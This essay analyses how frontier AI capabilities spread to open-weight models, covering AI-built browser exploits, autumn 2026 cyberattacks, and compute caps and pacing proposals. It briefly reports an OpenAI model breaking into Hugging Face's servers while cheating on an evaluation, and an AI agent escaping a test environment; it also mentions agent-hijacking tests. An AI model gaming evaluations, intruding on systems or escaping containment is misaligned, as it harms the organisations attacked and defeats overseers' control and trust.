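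Updates are much slower. The Decoder notes that even Microsoft's automatic service for organisations takes seven days to get a patch to 90% of registered devices, and eleven days to force a restart. Many organisations take longer because they test patches first to avoid crashes or have to shut a system down to install them. Most cyberattacks already use known flaws that the victim has not patched, as Axios points out, so faster attacks make an existing weakness more dangerous.

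Epoch AI's October experiment with GLM-5.3 showed that a criminal no longer needs a restricted model to turn security fixes into attacks. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that the model used fixes Mozilla had not yet shipped to build attacks that worked on every Firefox version released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost $1,000 and took less than two days. The whole project, including preparation, cost more than $100,000, so the first attack was far more expensive than the next. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending.

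An individual can easily afford $1,000, and a payment of that size would not stand out in a cloud company's accounts. None of the companies whose services the researchers used refused the work. No rule on training runs or large clusters would have stopped these attacks once GLM-5.3 was public.

Defenders can still shorten the time that users are exposed. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week. If a fix becomes public just after one update and an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw, users are exposed for about five days until the next update. Ament and colleagues recommend shipping fixes sooner and keeping them private until they are ready. They also reported a previously unknown Firefox flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it on 27 October.

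Open-source projects struggle to keep fixes private because their volunteers discuss and write code in public. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch was available, given only a rough idea of what the flaw concerned. If a rumour is enough, as Schneier suggests, projects will have to ship repairs faster and change how they handle security reports.

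The result from Ament and colleagues shows that the advantage defenders get from patching depends on speed, and that models are cutting the time attackers need faster than many organisations can cut the time they take to patch. The result concerns one browser and one period of risk, and the failure on Chrome shows that targets differ. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

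### The attacks of autumn 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers combine freely available hacking software, intended for security testing, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide unauthorised access to closed models. One of these hacking tools was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October.

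The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses. According to the NCSC, their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked before, but made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. Attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agency said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though future tools may be quieter.

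Three weeks earlier, officials had reported that exploitation was not yet rising in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. Both accounts can be true if attackers were mostly using AI on old weaknesses. The autumn attacks are therefore weak evidence about what happens when criminals start making full use of Mythos-level abilities, but stronger evidence that many organisations were not taking basic security precautions, even after months of warnings.

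A well-run organisation can follow the NCSC's advice and protect itself without knowing who has which model, but small companies, hospitals and local councils often lack the staff or money to do so. An attacker with a cheap model can try all of them and needs only a few to be poorly protected.

David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. An attacker whose AI agent makes a mistake usually loses a few dollars and tries again, while a defender's agent may shut down a working system by mistake. This difference would remain even if both sides had the same model.

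Meanwhile, the leading developers' models have become more capable. On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Zero Energy has stronger security than the network that Mythos Preview solved in April, and AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. OpenAI's safeguards were off for the tests, so the public would not get the same results from the models on sale.

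The NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. If open-weight models lag GPT-6.2 Astra by the four to seven months that AISI measured for earlier models, they will reach its level between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that the earlier lag may not predict how quickly other developers match the latest advances, but an organisation planning its defences would be unwise to count on more time.

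### Arguments for and against open weights

The spread that helps attackers also has benefits, including lower prices. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 a task for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, another pair with similar ability, cost $12.50 and $0.28 respectively. This competition also gives the leading companies a reason to lower their prices.

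Users of an open-weight model can keep their data on their own computers and adapt the model to their work, and its developer can't change it or take it away. Individuals and small research groups have a wider range of interests than companies, so Pilz and colleagues expect them to find new uses once they have access. Some safety research, including part of AISI's, also requires the weights.

Defenders sometimes need a model without restrictions, as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, found in July 2026. After an AI agent broke into its servers, its staff tried to investigate with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Willison quotes the company's complaint that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while its own team was blocked. The staff switched to running GLM-5.2 on their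 own machines. In *The Attack, the Defender and the Same AI Capability*, fdaudens points out that this also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

The attacker turned out to be one of OpenAI's models, which was trying to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and begun its investigation with open models before the two companies made contact.

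This is a good argument against relying only on closed models with strict filters, but a weaker one for publishing the most capable models immediately. GLM-5.2 was sufficient despite being several months behind the frontier, so a defender in that position would have lost little if developers had waited before publishing anything stronger. Developers of closed models could also approve trusted security teams in advance, though this would help an established company like Hugging Face more than a small one that has never needed such access before.

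Supporters of open weights can also argue that criminals would still have AI tools if those weights were kept private. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets sell modified models, ways around closed models' safeguards and complete hacking services. The NCSC likewise lists illegal resellers alongside open models. But the developer of a closed model can cut off a reseller it discovers, which nobody can do to a downloaded copy. Open weights therefore help criminals most where a provider would otherwise have detected the misuse, and least where criminals already have a reliable alternative.

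The disagreement is mainly about how much extra harm each release causes and how quickly defenders can use the same model. The benefits easily justify a release that adds little to what attackers already have. If a model makes a new kind of attack possible, delaying its release by a few months slightly inconveniences users and gives defenders time to prepare. In biology, where defenders may never catch up, even a large economic benefit might not justify publication.

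An open-weight model can also put its users at risk. CAISI tested whether attackers could hijack an AI agent running on GLM-5.2, making it follow their instructions instead of its user's. Publicly known attacks never succeeded, and the model resisted expert testers better than other open-weight models did, though less well than the American closed models. These results could justify keeping GLM-5.2 out of a power station's control systems, but they would hardly justify keeping it out of every office.

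## What happens to the spread when frontier training is capped or paused

Defenders had only a few months to prepare for the hacking abilities that appeared in April 2026. Slowing the leading developers would give defenders longer to prepare for the next advance. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Such a slowdown would delay new dangerous capabilities, but existing ones would keep getting cheaper, and more developers would catch up with the leaders.

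### The three actors with a frozen leader

In the three-actor example, just after the first tenfold efficiency gain, the large investor scores 10, the secondary actor 8 and the individual 5. Suppose a government then bars the large investor from exceeding 10, while efficiency keeps improving for everyone.

| Further efficiency gain | Large investor without the cap | Large investor with the cap | Secondary actor | Individual | Cost of a score of 10 |
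|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 8 | 5 | $1 billion |
| 100-fold | 12 | 10 | 10 | 7 | $10 million |
| 100,000-fold | 15 | 10 | 13 | 10 | $10,000 |

The cap stops the performance effect for the large investor, but the access effect continues, so smaller actors can catch up. The secondary actor catches up after a further 100-fold efficiency gain, which takes 1.5 years if costs fall 22.4-fold a year and 3.4 years if they fall 3.9-fold. The individual needs a further 100,000-fold gain, which takes 3.7 to 8.5 years at the same rates.

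A cap that names particular companies soon stops working, because the secondary actor continues to 13 and becomes the new leader. To hold the frontier at 10, the government has to extend the cap to everyone who reaches that level. If each tenfold fall in price again multiplies the number of able organisations by ten, the government must supervise ten at first and 1,000 by the time the secondary actor catches up. The waits also assume that followers train their own models, but a cap on training doesn't stop the large investor from publishing its weights.

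The performance ceilings that Pilz and colleagues describe affect the spread in the same way as a cap, since followers approach a leader that can no longer improve. Pilz and colleagues warn that near a ceiling, defenders may have little or no performance advantage, so their success depends on whether the capability favours attack or defence. This would also be true under a cap. Software owners would at least face a fixed level of attack and could keep repairing flaws until few remained that a model with a score of 10 could find. In biology, defences take much longer to build, so widespread access to models with a score of 10 could be dangerous even if no model ever reached 11.

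### What each kind of limit stops

A government could limit a model's measured performance, the compute that goes into it, or the research that makes training more efficient. With the secondary actor's budget constant, hardware improving 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, the results are:

| Limit | Leader's performance | Time until the secondary actor reaches the leader's starting level |
|---|---|---|
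| None | Keeps rising | 3.4 years |
| Performance | Fixed | 3.4 years |
| Training compute | Rises with better algorithms | 3.4 years |
| Training compute and all algorithmic research | Fixed | 13.7 years |

A compute limit preserves the leader's advantage for longer than a performance limit. Both actors benefit from better algorithms, so the secondary actor catches up only when it can afford as many operations as the leader. With a fixed budget, it has to wait 13.7 years for hardware to become 100 times cheaper. But the leader's models keep improving in the meantime and may gain new dangerous capabilities.

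Only the research limit slows the access effect. It is also the hardest to enforce, because new ideas can come from universities and small companies as well as frontier developers. None of the limits in the table affects hardware, which would keep getting cheaper.

### What followers lose when the frontier stops

The table assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate whatever the leaders do. That is doubtful, because followers learn from the leaders.

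Followers can still distill a frozen leader's model. If algorithms improve 6-fold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated excluding distilled models, and hardware improves 1.4-fold, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget needs about 2.2 years to catch up. If distillation cuts the compute it needs to a third, the follower saves about six months, but only once, because the leader produces no better teacher. The last stretch is also harder because the follower has no teacher better than the model it is trying to match. If the leader is capped at a score of 10, a student trying to reach 10 can learn only from models that score 10 or less, whereas an uncapped leader would have moved on to 12 and could have taught a student with a score of 9 or 10.

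A leading developer whose training is capped or paused also demonstrates fewer new methods that followers can copy, as OpenAI did when it showed with o1 that reasoning training works. Followers would then have to pay for more failed experiments of their own.

Scale-dependent gains shrink as well, because part of each year's apparent progress comes from the growth of training runs. Forethought uses projections from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to compare efficiency gains with and without that growth. From 2017 to 2025, algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient, doubling about every seven months, but with compute held at 10^18 FLOP the gain would have been only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

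Most of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer. In the paper's experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 28-fold at 10^17, which implies roughly 60-fold at 10^18. Everything else over the eight years then contributed a factor of about 2.6, which matches the paper's 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts models multiplied by its 1.3-fold gain from refinements to the Transformer. Unless someone invents another method as important as the Transformer, progress at a fixed amount of compute could be much slower than a 13-month doubling time suggests.

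These projections appear to come from an earlier version of the paper. The current version reports a total gain of about 3,360-fold for a notable model in 2023 and a yearly rate of 2.1-fold for leading models, well below 3.5-fold. The finding that progress is slower at fixed compute does not depend on the exact figures, but the estimates of 13 and seven months might.

If these rates applied to the secondary actor and hardware still improved 1.4-fold a year, it would wait 4.8 years without growth in compute and 2.9 years with it. So a freeze might slow the spread considerably. But the projections cover only prediction error after initial training and leave out better data, distillation and reasoning training. Scher's estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which includes later training, is that the compute needed for a given capability halves every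 two to three months. Some of that progress would stop if the leaders stopped advancing. But followers could keep improving their data under a freeze, and better data accounted for most of the efficiency gain in Patel and Han's small training runs, which was about 1.9-fold a year.

Followers can also keep increasing their compute during a freeze on the leaders. A company that increases its training compute from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP gets more out of every scale-dependent method it already knows, even if the leaders have stopped at 10^26.

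### A worldwide limit of 10^24 FLOP

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal that Forethought discusses, would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and prohibit some algorithmic research. It describes banning research as "controversial and normally a bad idea", but necessary in this case because the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

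This limit of 10^24 FLOP would apply to followers as well as leaders. It would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3 (about 3.5 × 10^24) and Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10^24), but not the *Thomson* project's large model (4.6 × 10^23).

Without the research ban, legal training runs would gradually reach today's capabilities. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5, so a developer that matched Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 times less compute would have a model near GPT-5's level within the limit. That would take about nine months if algorithms improve 10-fold a year, 19 months at 3-fold and almost three years at 1.9-fold.

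Forethought argues that scale dependence makes the ban less necessary. If most past progress came from using known methods in ever larger runs, a hard cap on compute also prevents much of the algorithmic progress that would have weakened it. But scale dependence works against plans that let compute grow while trying to slow research. *AI 2040*, Forethought's example of such a plan, would let the largest runs grow from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035. At such scales, good methods become hard to miss. If nobody had discovered the Transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100 in a frontier run.

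Past progress may be a poor guide to what researchers would find under a cap. Forethought suggests that each new scale of compute makes different methods worth finding. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would keep developers at a scale they have already explored, which is a reason to expect few surprises. A cap imposed after further growth might leave them with many promising, untried ideas.

A government that wants to hold capabilities constant without banning research has to keep lowering the limit on training compute. If compute efficiency triples every year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. A single server with eight B200 chips, at 30% utilisation, would need almost six years for a run at the original limit but 11 weeks for one at the lower limit. Inspectors would therefore have to watch more computers every year, including smaller ones, even if the world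 stopped making chips.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how countries could check each other's compliance. Countries would first locate the chips, then rule out sites that cannot support a large training run, and finally check what the remaining sites do. Ruling out sites becomes harder as distributed training improves, because several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a prohibited run together. A state that wanted to cheat would have good reason to split a run this way, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

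They recommend tracking chips through the narrow supply chain rather than searching for secret buildings. Data centres could then record how they use their chips and show that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few to complete a prohibited training run. Inspectors could check these records by repeating some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. Physical inspections could start immediately, but most of the technical methods need years of development.

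Another method would restrict the connections between groups of chips. A group could still send and receive enough data to answer users' questions, but not enough to join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and slow ones to the outside. Such a group of B200s, at 30% utilisation, would take about four and a half months to reach 10^24 FLOP and 3.7 years to reach 10^25. The restriction would therefore protect well against runs the size of GPT-5's but poorly against a run just over the proposed limit.

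### Amodei's speed limit

AI companies' proposals from late 2026 are much milder than a worldwide cap. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. It outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place evaluators inside the companies, set a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and provide a way to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already follows a 14-day version.

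Slowing frontier progress would have some of the same effects as stopping it. In May 2026, open-weight models trailed the frontier by 8 points on Epoch AI's index. If they kept improving at the frontier's usual 14 points a year, they would close that gap about seven months after the leaders stopped, or about 14 months after the leaders slowed to half that pace. Catching up would probably take longer in both cases, because followers' progress depends partly on the leaders'.

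Amodei does address followers, at least those in China. In the September essay, he asked the United States to seek agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in the second essay he endorses the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills and argues that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

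How long developers could wait without losing their lead depends on how the lead is measured. By Raschka's count of about three months, a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most of the lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro. CAISI estimates a lead of eight months over DeepSeek V4 Pro, which leaves much more time. The wait would set developers back by less than its full length, because people could continue their research and older models could still help them.

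Tighter chip controls would slow Chinese developers' training, but their methods would keep improving and their published models would still reach everyone else. An agreement with China could cover both the methods and the models, so it matters more than export controls for limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities.

### OpenAI's shared limits and Kaplan's reply

Pachocki had proposed in November that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman extended the idea to limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods and human abilities improve, but would have to show adequate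 safeguards before passing each one.

Of the 2026 proposals, a limit on loss comes closest to the frozen-leader case. It also avoids one weakness of compute thresholds, which go out of date as algorithms improve. A developer that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute is still subject to the same limit.

That helps only if the developer has joined the agreement and someone measures its models. Altman and Brockman ask every frontier lab to make the commitment and want common rules so that cautious developers are not left behind. OpenAI had stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and it says the competitive disadvantage is real. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the post names no first limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty for breaking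 the rules. Those details would decide whether the limits bind followers. A company 8 points behind loses nothing by signing, but its incentive to leave grows as it approaches the limit. At the UN Security Council in September, Altman called for countries to adopt shared standards, which could eventually bring in more developers than a voluntary agreement among today's leaders.

Kaplan replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, while o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would therefore stop the weaker model first. Developers could also change their training to worsen the measured loss without making the model less capable. A limit on initial training would also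 encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways.

Because of the first drawback, the frontier would not really freeze for followers. The leaders' models would keep improving through reinforcement learning, and customers could still collect new outputs for distillation. Kaplan wants developers to also track overall capability after training, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Tracking these would make it harder for leaders to get around a limit and give a government more information about what followers are about to acquire, but it would not slow followers down.

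### Methods that developers find but cannot use

According to Lorica, Anthropic also objects that developers under such a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call such unused progress an overhang, and warn that other actors could speed up if it leaked or was stolen.

In the three-actor example, suppose the large investor finds methods that make training 100 times more efficient, but the cap stops it from using them to go beyond a score of 10. If the secondary actor steals the methods, it rises from 8 to 10 at once. If the large investor breaks the agreement, or the government lifts the cap, the large investor jumps from 10 to 12 with little warning. A long cap could end with several developers at the old frontier and one far beyond it within months.

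Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit. An overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the delay did good, and governments might keep the limit or lift it gradually. They also point out that other ways of slowing down create overhangs. For example, a mandatory wait before deployment leaves a developer with a capable model it has not yet used. Amodei's speed limit would have the same effect. The model's security matters during the wait, because a thief could use it without waiting.

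They would prefer to add limits on research into better initial training. Forethought's argument that a cap makes research limits less necessary does not easily apply to OpenAI's proposal, because a limit on loss does not hold compute constant. Companies could keep buying chips and use them for more and more reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning is as scale-dependent as Forethought suspects, developers would still discover new methods that work best at large scale, and followers could use those methods once they had enough compute.
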